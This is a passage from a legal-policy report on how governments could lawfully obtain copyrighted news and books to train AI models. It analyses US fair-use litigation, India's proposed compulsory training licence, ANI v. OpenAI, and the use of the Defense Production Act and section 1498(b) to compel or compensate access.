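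The department's legal argument depends on separating three stages. Developers acquire and store works, copy them again to train a model, and then let users obtain outputs from it. Each stage may raise its own copyright questions, and the department defended only the training stage. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 *Warhol* decision, under which the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another. An appeals court had earlier taken a similar approach to Google's scanning of library books, separately analysing the search function, the short extracts shown to users, and the libraries' own downloads.

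The department has a strong case if training is judged separately from a model's outputs. Training shows no text to the public, so it cannot replace a newspaper article, and its purpose is to build a tool rather than to inform readers. If a chatbot later reproduces an article, the publisher can sue over that output. The department also rejected Chhabria's dilution theory, arguing that copyright protects an author's expression but does not protect an entire genre from competition. Its lawyers pointed out that Joan Didion typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how his sentences worked, and that nobody would make her pay Hemingway whenever she published. The comparison is less convincing than it looks, because Chhabria was worried about the number of competing works a model can produce, which is far more than one writer could.

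The department's statement begins and ends with the national-security argument. It cites a warning from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that failure to adopt AI could hinder national security. AI can analyse intelligence, improve weapons such as drones, and recommend targets. The department argued that foreign adversaries want the same abilities, so legal rules that make it much harder to build a robust American AI industry threaten security and help rivals who do not face those rules. It also argued that language models can help security officials draw inferences from the uncopyrightable facts in New York Times articles.

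Security is not one of the four fair-use factors, so the department had to argue it under the fourth. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the public benefits of copying alongside the copyright owner's losses. But it asked whether those benefits relate to copyright's concern for creative expression. Better missile targeting does not. The department replied that the creative benefits of language models often overlap with their security benefits. This is true of a general-purpose model, but it makes security an additional reason to value the model rather than an independent ground for fair use.

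Even if American security requires capable models, the department's case for letting developers train them without paying also requires evidence that licensing would seriously impede development. The department warned that licensing costs would hamper innovation, but it took no position on whether a licensing system would be financially or logistically feasible.

The Copyright Office's 2025 report on generative AI training took a different view of market harm from the Justice Department's, and appeared to endorse a theory like Chhabria's. The Justice Department told Stein that the report deserved no deference, called its reasoning threadbare, and noted that the head of the Office was contesting her removal. A judge can decide which analysis is better, but having two official analyses makes it harder to present either as the considered position of the United States.

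The news organisations asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use. Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports their complaint that the technology companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026), OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Stein could accept both figures, because OpenAI's measures outputs and the publishers' measures inputs. Which figure matters more depends on whether he accepts the department's separation of training from output.

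Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) described the case in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives 6 November as the deadline for the final briefs.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Four weeks after the department's filing, the Third Circuit appeals court in Philadelphia decided the Ross case. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls the decision the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Ross Intelligence had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Ross trained it on about 25,000 memos, written by a contractor, that paired legal questions with passages. The contractor drew many of the questions from headnotes, the short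 summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The trial court had found that Ross infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the court emphasised that Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised its service by comparing it with Westlaw, and some law firms switched. In passages quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the judges accepted that training was an "intermediate step" that might make the use slightly different. But they judged the use by the product Ross was building and called it "minimally transformative at best".

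The Third Circuit's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's. The department wanted judges to assess training separately from what the model later does, but the court assessed it by the service it was meant to improve. Ross brought the department's statement to the court's attention, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross's defence, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. Ross also argued in March that fair use for AI training was "paramount" to national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ross Invokes Anthropic National Security Clash in Fair Use Case* (2026). The judges described the dispute as an ordinary copyright case and ruled against Ross.

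The decision does not bind Stein, whose court is in a different circuit. Ross's program also could only return existing passages, whereas a language model writes new text. Commentators disagree about the decision's reach. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, concludes that the court's analysis gives those defendants cause for concern. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. Ross has asked all the judges of the Third Circuit to rehear the case, contending that the panel "asked the wrong question" throughout, according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

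Under the reasoning in Ross, the intended use of a government's model could decide whether training it was lawful. An agency that trained a model on newspapers to help analysts sort foreign documents would not be competing with the newspapers. A public chatbot that answered citizens' questions about the news would be much closer to Ross's search engine, even if the government offered it for free.

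### The ministry at the paywall

Copyright exceptions give the ministry that wants the newspaper's archive broader permission to use it than deposit law does. In an EU country, the ministry can ask the national library to train the model under Article 3, which applies even if the publisher has opted out. In Japan, the ministry itself could rely on Article 30-4 unless the publisher showed unreasonable prejudice. In the United States, it could claim fair use, with a reasonable chance of success if the model did not compete with the newspaper.

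None of these rules obliges the publisher to open its archive. If the library subscribes, it has lawful access to the articles its subscription covers, though it may have to argue about how quickly it can download them. Article 3 gives the library no right to a subscription if the publisher refuses to sell one. Singapore's statute expressly rules out circumventing the paywall. American law separately bans circumventing technical locks, so a ministry that broke through the paywall could be liable even if the training was fair use.

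The American ministry could try to follow Anthropic's example by buying old printed issues and scanning them. That might work for a newspaper whose old issues are widely sold second-hand, but not for articles that appeared only online. Even while arguing for free training, the Justice Department observed that publishers can still sell developers access to paywalled and proprietary material, however the courts rule on training. The newspaper could therefore still set a price for its archive or refuse to sell.

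## Compulsory licences: India's proposal and its precedents

A compulsory licence pays rights holders a set amount, unlike most copyright exceptions, but takes away the power to refuse that they have under an ordinary licence. India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT) proposed such a licence for AI training in its working paper *One Nation One License One Payment*, published on 8 December 2025.

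### Licences for music

The best-known compulsory licence dates from 1909, when the US Congress feared that one company would acquire exclusive rights to enough songs to monopolise the market for player-piano rolls. Congress decided that once a songwriter had allowed someone to make a mechanical recording of a song, anyone else could record it too for two cents a copy. American bands still use this "mechanical licence" to release cover versions without asking the songwriter.

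Congress grants the permission, but a panel of three Copyright Royalty Judges sets the rates. Since 2021 a non-profit called the Mechanical Licensing Collective has collected payments from streaming services and passed them on to songwriters and music publishers. The services report which songs they played, so the collective can usually work out what each song has earned. AI developers could not supply comparable information, because nobody has a reliable way to measure how much one work contributed to a large model.

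A set price can also last too long. The American rate stayed at two cents until 1978, while consumer prices rose more than sixfold. The U.S. Copyright Office prefers collective bargaining to a compulsory licence for AI partly because such rates are hard to undo.

India already has compulsory licences for cover versions and broadcasting. According to DPIIT, FM stations in one dispute had to pay music owners 2% of their advertising revenue. But broadcasting rates take years to set, and stations must identify and pay many separate owners.

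### Extended collective licences

An extended collective licence starts as a voluntary agreement. An organisation that represents many rights holders of one kind, such as authors of books, negotiates terms with a user, and the law then extends the agreement to authors who are not members of the organisation. The Nordic countries introduced the idea in the 1960s, and Norway's National Library has used such agreements to put books online. Unlike a compulsory licence, an extended collective licence lets the organisation reject an offer and usually lets individual authors opt out.

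The opt-out is a drawback for a state that wants a complete national corpus, since the reluctant newspaper publisher in the earlier example would use it. In its working paper, the Indian committee objected on other grounds: an organisation that controlled a whole field could demand royalties that large companies could afford and startups could not, and fields without an organisation would stay outside the system. The U.S. Copyright Office was more favourable and suggested considering extended collective licences as a fallback.

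### What the working paper proposes

Most technology companies that the committee heard from wanted a free exception for training, while every content industry representative wanted voluntary licences. A majority of the committee chose a mandatory licence with payment. India's electronics and IT ministry supported this, arguing that a self-reliant AI industry needs large amounts of high-quality data. The government's IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of more than 103 billion rupees, already funds startups that develop language models. The licence would apply to both those startups and foreign developers.

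The licence would cover every copyrighted work that a developer has accessed lawfully, and rights holders could not opt out. Developers would still have to pay for access to paywalled works, but could then train on them without further consent. Our newspaper publisher could still refuse to sell bulk access, or raise the price to recover what it could no longer charge for training. The committee wanted to prevent rights holders from holding out, but those with paywalls could apparently still do so.

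Developers would pay nothing until they earned money from a model, and would then owe a fixed percentage of their gross global revenue from it each year. The paper does not propose a percentage. A committee of officials and legal, economic and technical experts, with one member each from the AI industry and the collecting body, would set the rate and review it every three years. Anyone affected could challenge the rate in court. The electronics ministry wanted to exempt developers below a minimum revenue, but most of the drafting committee thought this unnecessary because a startup with little revenue would owe little.

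These payment rules would favour a national AI program. A ministry that gave its model away would apparently owe nothing, because it would have no revenue. If a company acquired the model and sold it, the company would have to pay.

A new non-profit, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, would collect the royalty. Its members would be one organisation for each class of work, such as music or literature. Developers would disclose the broad types and sources of their training data but would not have to list individual works. The collective would use these disclosures to divide the royalty between classes, and each member organisation would then pay the rights holders in its class.

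Authors could receive money without joining an organisation, but they would have to register their works with it. The licence would also cover unregistered works, so an author who had never heard of the scheme could not withhold her books and would receive nothing for them. If a field had no organisation, the collective would keep that field's money for three years and then put it into a welfare fund for its creators.

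The duty to pay would also apply to existing models that still earn revenue. The committee argued that new developers would otherwise bear a cost that established ones had avoided. It is unclear whether developers would owe royalties on revenue from earlier years. Paying would not necessarily settle disputes over past copying, which courts would continue to judge under existing law.

The committee left liability for infringing outputs to a second paper, so the licence might not cover the release of a model that had memorised articles.

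### A hypothetical royalty

The figures in this example are hypothetical, except the percentages for the three value tiers, which come from an illustration in the working paper. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year worldwide from a model and pays a royalty of 2%, as in the radio dispute, or $20 million. It has disclosed that 80% of its training data was literary works, so the organisation for that class receives $16 million. Rights holders have registered four million literary works.

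The organisation could pay the same amount for every registered work, or it could score works on measures such as website traffic, past licensing and awards, and sort them into tiers. High-value works would share 60% of the money, medium-value works 30%, and low-value works 10%.

| Method | Registered works | Share of the pool | Payment per work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 4,000,000 | $16 million | $4.00 |
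| By value: high | 200,000 | $9.6 million | $48.00 |
| By value: medium | 1,000,000 | $4.8 million | $4.80 |
| By value: low | 2,800,000 | $1.6 million | $0.57 |

A newspaper with 500,000 registered articles would receive $2 million under equal division, but about $286,000 if all its articles were in the lowest tier. Under equal division, which ignores length, a novelist would receive $4 for a book, the same as the newspaper would get for a three-paragraph news item. Rights holders would therefore gain by registering many short works. The value method reduces this problem but rewards popularity, so a dictionary of a minority language could earn less than a celebrity's memoir even if the dictionary improved the model more.

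### Objections from industry and lawyers

Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented from the committee's proposal. It wanted a free exception for commercial and non-commercial training. Rights holders could have opted out with a machine-readable notice on open websites, and by contract for works behind paywalls. The majority replied that opt-outs would reduce the supply of training data, and that small creators often do not know how to opt out or cannot tell whether a developer has honoured an opt-out.

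That is a good argument against relying on opt-outs, but it does not justify charging developers on their global revenue. If the hypothetical developer earned only 5% of its revenue in India, its $20 million royalty would equal 40% of its Indian revenue. If twenty countries charged the same royalty, the developer would owe 40% of its global revenue. A royalty on Indian revenue alone would avoid this.

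Rights holders mainly object to losing the power to refuse a licence. Copyright Alliance (2026) told the Indian government that a blanket licence would make creators subsidise wealthy AI companies that can afford to license works directly. It also complained that the committee had not fully examined the growing market for direct licences.

DPIIT had anticipated this objection, arguing that developers cannot negotiate with millions of owners and that models would be worse and more biased without the works they failed to license. This is convincing for folk songs, personal websites and out-of-print books, whose owners are hard to find. It is less convincing for newspapers, because the working paper lists OpenAI's deals with the Associated Press, News Corp and Le Monde. The committee could have limited the licence to works that developers cannot practically license, but the state would then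 have had to bargain for many of the newspapers it wanted.

Some lawyers question the basis for any payment. In *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, Agrawal (2026) objects that the committee designed a remedy without establishing that training wrongs anyone under existing law. Sudheendra, in *ANI v OpenAI*, notes that the committee left open whether training infringes copyright. A defender of the proposal could reply that a parliament may create a right to payment without first finding that anyone broke the law, and that legal uncertainty is a reason to legislate.

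But a payment that does not compensate for infringement looks rather like a tax. Scaria (2026) applies that label to the Indian remuneration proposals, though only as a question in his title, *An AI Tax in the Name of Copyright?* The comparison has some force, because the royalty would depend on what a developer earned and not on how much it copied, and some of the money would go to welfare funds instead of the owners of the works. The best reply is that bodies run by rights holders would distribute the money, which would not go into the state's general budget. DPIIT also notes that copyright societies already use surveys and statistical estimates to distribute some royalties they cannot match to particular works.

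The proposal was also a change of policy. According to *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, India's commerce ministry said in February 2024 that existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside the Copyright Act's exceptions. The committee answered that startups could not afford long negotiations and that waiting for the courts to settle the law might not be the best course.

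### ANI v. OpenAI

A suit that could settle the question was already before the Delhi High Court. ANI, an Indian news agency, had sued OpenAI in 2024 for training ChatGPT's models on its articles, and sought an injunction to stop OpenAI from storing or using its works. By October 2024, OpenAI had excluded ANI's website from future training without conceding liability, according to Mondaq's *India's first GenAI litigation and the case for a statutory licensing model*.

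Justice Amit Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction against OpenAI on 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings, according to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls this the first Indian decision to consider whether training a language model on copyrighted material infringes copyright. OpenAI admitted that it had temporarily stored ANI's articles during training. As Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains, Bansal held that this storage engaged the reproduction right but that fair dealing protected it. Fair dealing is narrower than American fair use because it applies only to purposes listed in the Copyright Act. Surprisingly for a case about a commercial chatbot, the judge relied on the clause for private or personal use, including research.

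exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* reports that ANI also had not shown memorisation or damage to its market, and that the court found no substantial similarity between ChatGPT's outputs and ANI's articles. A publisher that could extract its articles from a model would have a stronger case.

The judge and the committee agreed that developers cannot negotiate with everyone. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that Bansal thought developing language models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources, and that the court differed with the working paper. The committee had concluded that developers should have automatic permission and pay for it, while Bansal's provisional view was that they already have permission under existing law and owe nothing. The committee had also considered fair dealing too narrow and too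 dependent on the facts of each case to give developers legal certainty.

The suit continues, and the interim findings do not bind the court's final judgment. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026), an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, warned developers against reading too much into the order. BananaIP's *AI Training, Copyright and Fair Dealing* describes the finding as one about temporary storage of publicly available works. A ministry would want to keep a paywalled archive for years, so the order would be an especially weak basis for a state corpus.

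The order changes the bargaining over the proposed licence. If the final judgment agrees with the order, developers will have little reason to accept a royalty, and publishers that opposed the compulsory licence may come to prefer it to no payment.

The government has not kept to its timetable. According to a news report on LexisNexis, the senior official Himani Pande said when the government released the working paper that a second paper would follow in about two months, and the government was then likely to propose amending the Copyright Act. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported on 4 October that the committee had still not prepared the second paper.

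### Proposals in Europe and Australia

DPIIT cites two studies for the European Parliament that recommend schemes close to India's. One proposes an exception for AI training with a right to payment that authors cannot sign away, though its draft text lets rights holders opt out. The other advises against opt-outs and favours a statutory licence, with a royalty just high enough to keep creators producing new work. Any such law would also have to respect treaty limits on copyright exceptions.

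Australia ruled out a text-and-data-mining exception on 26 October 2025 and began consulting on licensing models instead, according to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*. The collecting society Copyright Agency (2025) told the government that it knew of no market failure in licensing text and images for AI, which would remove the usual reason for a compulsory licence. But in its *PC TDM exception Q&A*, the society asks the government for a scheme outside copyright law to compensate Australians whose works overseas developers have already used for training abroad.

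The advocacy group Good Ancestors has proposed a permit for AI training and a fund for creators. Its chief executive argued in *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (The Strategist, 2026) that AI companies want to train frontier models in Australia but may go elsewhere if the copyright dispute continues.

Australia also has an older compulsory licence that is closer to a national AI program than any music licence. Its federal, state and territory governments can copy works for their own services without permission, in return for payment. Copyright Agency manages this licence and a similar one for education, according to IFRRO (2025), the international federation of reproduction rights organisations. An Australian ministry could argue that training a model for its own staff is a government service like any other, but that argument would be harder to make for a model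 it released to companies.

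## American defence powers and government use of copyrighted works

The United States has a law that resembles Australia's licence for government copying. Under section 1498(b) of title 28 of the US Code, a copyright owner whose work a federal agency infringes can claim money but cannot stop the copying. The agency still has to obtain a copy of the work. The Defense Production Act might help, because it lets the president order companies to supply goods and services for national defence. No administration appears to have used either law to obtain text for AI training. But in *Anthropic’s Settlement Shows the U.S. Can’t Afford AI Copyright Lawsuits* (2025), Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, proposed using the Defense Production Act to make copyright owners license their works to AI developers.

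### The powers in the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before other customers' orders. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, according to Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*. This power is useful when a supplier has more orders than it can fill. A newspaper can send the same files to any number of customers, so an agency would gain little from having its order filled first.

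Title I also gives the president a stronger power. He can require anyone he finds capable to accept and perform a contract, and he can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. During the coronavirus pandemic, the Trump and Biden administrations redirected medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Presidents have otherwise hardly used the power since the 1950s, according to James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites (not the Baker of the copyright proposal).

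Commerce Department rules limit these powers. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer that will not meet its usual terms. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) sets out two findings that the president may also have to make. The material must be scarce and essential to national defence, and the government must have no other way to meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Act requires these findings for orders that control a material's general distribution in that market, so an order to every publisher in the country would probably need them, but an order to one newspaper might not.

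Title VII lets the president demand reports and records from companies. Under Title III, the president can offer them loans, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. In October 2026, for example, Trump said he would invoke the Act to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026). The original Act also had titles on requisitioning property and controlling prices and wages, but Congress let those powers lapse in the 1950s.

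### Reporting duties and the threat to Anthropic

President Biden applied Title VII to AI in 2023 through Executive Order 14110, since rescinded. The order required AI companies to report on their training, their models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. It did not require anyone to hand over training data. A similar order to publishers could give officials a useful list of digital archives, their formats, and the companies that had licensed them. It could hardly give them the archives themselves, because the power exists to help officials administer the Act, whereas an agency would want the articles to train a model.

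The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in February 2026 involved much stronger powers. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the deadline, thought Hegseth probably meant Title I.

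In Rozenshtein's analysis, the government's chances depended on what it demanded. If it wanted Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that it was asking for the same model on different terms, and the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service, so the government was demanding a product the company offered to nobody. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. It would also have raised the question of whether the government can force a company to build a model that expresses values the company rejects.

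When the deadline passed, the government shut Anthropic out instead of compelling it to sell. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label fits badly with a claim that the country needs the company's technology so much that the government must compel access to it.

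A newspaper and an agency could have the same argument about terms. If the newspaper's subscriptions allow only personal reading, the agency could describe bulk access for training as the same archive on different terms. The newspaper would answer that it sells no such product. If it had never sold bulk files to anyone, its answer would be stronger than Anthropic's, because Anthropic was already supplying Claude to the Pentagon. But a publisher that has licensed its archive to an AI developer has already sold such access, so these deals could make publishers easier targets for compulsion.

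### Baker's case for compulsory training licences

Baker wrote soon after Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz*, a case over pirated books. Copyright owners had filed about forty suits against AI companies, and he expected appeals to last into the 2030s. American law lets an owner claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work without proving a loss, so a class action over many books can threaten to ruin even a company with a good legal defence. Baker feared that this would slow American AI, including military AI, while Chinese courts tolerated no such claims. He expected a bill in Congress to end in stalemate, so he suggested an executive order.

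Baker's first premise is that copyright owners supply an essential component to a critical defence industry. He thinks they acknowledged this by suing, but an owner who objects to unauthorised copying has not offered to supply anything. The premise still has some support, because models need text and the military uses models. It is harder to say whether the Act's wording covers what Baker wants from the owners.

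The Act defines "materials" to include raw materials, commodities, components, products and items of supply, along with technical information ancillary to their use. A newspaper archive supplied as files could be a product, particularly if the publisher already sells such files. Permission to copy the articles is harder to fit into the definition because it is a legal right rather than an item to be delivered. The reference to technical information does not help much, since it suggests something like the manual for a machine.

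The Act defines services to include any effort needed to develop or produce a "critical technology item". Rozenshtein notes that the government could use this wording to argue that retraining Claude is a service. It could argue something similar about a publisher exporting its archive and sending it to a developer, but a promise not to sue requires no such effort. The best reply is that agencies already use priority orders to buy software, which companies normally supply under licence. But those companies have chosen to sell licences, whereas Baker's order would apply to owners who have refused.

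Baker's second premise is that the president may allocate these licences. He thinks the president could order owners to deliver them, or could himself license the works to any AI company working with the Defense Department. Korean War rationing gives him some support, because it also determined what private factories received. But rationing divides a limited supply, and training on a novel leaves just as much of it for everyone else, so it is hard to call the text scarce. Developers lack legal certainty, which the Act was not written to allocate.

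Courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, under which they doubt that Congress has given officials vast powers through ambiguous wording. The Supreme Court recently used it to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein adds that the Defense Production Act at least clearly authorises some economic compulsion, which helps the government. In his view, an order becomes harder to defend the further it departs from priority access to existing products. Baker's order would claim much more power than a threat to one defence contractor, because it would affect millions of authors and publishers and override remedies that Congress wrote into the Copyright Act.

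Baker's argument for getting past the Copyright Act relies on a phrase that lets the president act "without regard to the limitations of existing law". He attributes it to "section 3003(b)", evidently meaning section 303(b). That section is in Title III, where the phrase applies to the government's own purchases, purchase commitments and sales. The Congressional Research Service likewise describes section 303 as a power to offer financial incentives. Baker himself notes that the president still may not spend money Congress has not appropriated, a restriction that suits a purchasing power.

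This mistake badly weakens his argument. Section 303(b) can exempt officials from ordinary purchasing limits, but it does not exempt a Title I allocation order from copyright law. The allocation power also does not clearly allow the president to cancel claims over past copying, which are the claims that worried Baker. Section 303 might help an agency buy an archive from a willing publisher, but spending more than $50 million to address a shortfall requires an act of Congress.

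The third premise is that the executive branch can set the price. Baker thinks the president could probably set it himself, but prefers a neutral tribunal that would decide once what developers owe. He compares this with the compulsory licence for music, but Congress created both that licence and the board that sets its royalty.

Section 104 of the Defense Production Act is a more direct obstacle. Under it, the Act cannot be interpreted as authorising wage or price controls unless Congress first approves them by joint resolution. A single royalty fixed by a tribunal for all training licences would look very much like a price control. Baker could answer that the tribunal would only be calculating compensation for licences the president had allocated. Even so, the executive could not make the final decision on the amount, because courts decide what the Constitution requires the government to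 pay when it takes property.

Baker also invokes section 102, the Act's ban on hoarding, which the Justice Department enforced during the pandemic. It bars people from accumulating designated scarce materials beyond their reasonable needs or for resale above prevailing market prices. A novelist who keeps the copyright in her own book does neither. Baker puts an author's loss from one pirated download at "a couple of bucks", roughly the royalty on a sale, and treats that as the market value of a training licence. But buying a book does not give a reader the right to train a model on it. If developers pay more than a reader's price for that right, what they pay is better evidence of its market value.

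Six months before Baker's article, Matthew Sag (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about executive power in *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*. Sag, a law professor at Emory University, thinks that training AI is usually fair use. He told the White House that if the courts decided otherwise, the government should pass legislation to permit training. He saw no way to do so "through agency rulemaking or executive action". He did not discuss the Defense Production Act or explain his view at length, but the problems with Baker's second and third premises suggest that he was right.

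An order might still work even if it would not survive a legal challenge. Companies that defy the Act risk criminal penalties, so Rozenshtein expects a company would comply under protest and immediately ask a court to suspend the order. He also notes that a credible threat can be enough to change a company's behaviour. A small publisher with no lawyers of its own might accept a modest licence fee rather than wait to see whether the president would issue an order.

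### Section 1498(b): payment instead of an injunction

An agency that needs only permission to use a copyrighted work has a simpler option in section 1498(b). The section applies when the United States infringes a copyright, or when a contractor or anyone else does so for the government and with its "authorization or consent". The owner's only remedy is to sue the United States for money in the Court of Federal Claims. She can recover "reasonable and entire compensation", including the minimum statutory damages. She cannot sue the contractor, or get an injunction that would stop the copying or force the agency to delete its model.

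If the Defense Department trains a model on a publisher's books without permission and the publisher sues, the department can first argue that the training was fair use. The department owes nothing if that defence succeeds; otherwise, taxpayers compensate the publisher and the department keeps the model. This resembles a compulsory licence, except that a court sets the price for each claim after the copying. The agency can also settle with the owner before a suit begins. Unlike Baker's plan, this approach requires no new tribunal and no disputed reading of the word "materials".

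The award could vary greatly with how the court counts works. The minimum in ordinary copyright cases is $750 per work, usually only if the owner registered the work in time. The law treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. If each issue of a daily newspaper counts as one work, fifty years of issues make 18,250 works and a minimum award of about $13.7 million. If the court counted 500,000 articles separately, the minimum would be $375 million. The publisher could also try to prove that a licence would have cost more than the minimum.

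The requirement that a contractor act for the government excludes much of what AI companies do. A laboratory that builds a model solely for the Pentagon, under a contract that authorises the copying, should qualify. A company that trains a general model for the public and later sells the Pentagon access to it would struggle to show that it trained the model for the government. A contractor that kept the Pentagon's corpus and reused it for a commercial chatbot would lose protection for the new copies. The section also excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, so training in an overseas data centre could expose the contractor to a suit there.

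The section also would not protect a school or company that downloaded a finished model containing memorised articles, because it would be copying the articles for its own purposes and not for the government. The agency that released the model would still be safe from an injunction.

Section 1498(b) also does not give the government access to the text. A publisher can keep its paywall, decline to sell a subscription, and refuse to answer the agency's letters without breaking any law. A contractor could not rely on the section for protection from the separate ban on circumventing technical locks.

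### The Justice Department's footnote

The section came up in September 2026, when the Justice Department supported OpenAI's fair-use defence against the New York Times and other publishers. In a footnote to its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the department said it was not contending that the government had authorised or consented to any of the activities in the case, or that they were for the benefit of the United States. Those are the section's two conditions for protecting a private company.

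If the department had argued the opposite and the court had agreed, the publishers would have had to seek compensation from the government, and OpenAI would not have been liable for the activities covered. The position in the footnote spares taxpayers that cost. It is consistent with the department's argument that American security depends on a strong AI industry, despite a slight tension, because a company can help the country without working for the government. The footnote concerns only the activities in that litigation, so an agency can still authorise its own contractors to copy works in future.

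### The December deadline and the reform bill

Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended them to 11 December in a stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026). The Senate passed it 90–6 and the House 370–48 (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, 2026), and it became law on 2 September.

Congress had not agreed on another funding measure by 30 November. Trapnell (2026) reported that day, in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, that lawmakers would most likely pass a second stopgap. The White House had suggested funding the government until 31 March, while some Democrats preferred February. A new stopgap would extend the Act only if Congress again included a clause extending it. Section 1498(b) has no expiry date, so an agency could use it even if the Act lapsed.

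A longer-term House bill, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. It would confine Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. It would also delete "or appropriate" from the current "necessary or appropriate" test, so that an order would have to be necessary for national defence. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

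These limits would make Baker's plan harder, but a determined president could meet some of them. The president alone declares national emergencies, and could declare one over competition with China in AI. The bill would also limit control of a material's general distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. This would matter less for text than for copper, because factories need copper continuously, while a developer could copy an archive and train a model on it within the year.

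Another clause would let officials waive regulations to speed up the procurement of critical technologies under Title I. If a training corpus counted as part of such a technology, officials might waive the Commerce Department rule that lets companies reject orders for things they do not supply. But waiving that rule would not settle whether the Act itself authorises such orders.

The bill would raise the maximum fine for violating Title I from $10,000 to $100,000. The reporting power would let officials demand only essential information, excluding sensitive personal information, which a newspaper archive may well contain. Anyone challenging an action under the Act would have to sue in the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled for Valancourt Books in the deposit case.

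### The newspaper and the Pentagon

If the ministry in the earlier example were the US Defense Department, it could try to obtain the newspaper's archive in several ways.

| Power | Copy of the archive | Permission to train | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title I: priority orders | If the publisher already sells bulk files | If it already sells training licences | The department, on the publisher's usual terms |
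| Title I: compelled contracts and allocation | Possibly | Doubtful | The department, at a disputed price |
| Title III: purchases | From a willing seller | From a willing seller | The department |
| Title VII: information gathering | No, only facts about the archive | No | The publisher bears the cost of reporting |
| Section 1498(b) | No | The owner cannot stop the copying | The government, if the owner proves infringement |

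The most promising plan would combine the two laws. The department would use Title I to order the publisher to deliver the files and rely on section 1498(b) for the copying involved in training. This avoids the weakest part of Baker's proposal, because the department would not need to treat a copyright licence as a material or service. The department would still have to persuade a court that the Act covers a file the publisher has never sold in bulk.

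The department might avoid that dispute by using any digital files the newspaper has already sent the Copyright Office to register its issues. Section 1498(b) would prevent the publisher from getting an injunction for infringement if the government trained on those files. But officials would probably have to relax the Library of Congress's two-user limit on electronic deposits before they could assemble a corpus. The corpus would also omit any issues the publisher had not registered.

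The purpose of a model matters when the government wants to compel delivery of published works, but hardly at all when it wants to copy them. A model that helps military analysts read foreign news fits easily within the Defense Production Act. The Act's definition of national defence also covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, but a tutoring model for schools would be very hard to bring within it. Section 1498(b) has no such restriction, so an education department could copy the same newspaper and leave the publisher to claim compensation, though it would have to obtain the newspaper without using the Act.

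## Intelligence and emergency data powers in Britain, the European Union and China

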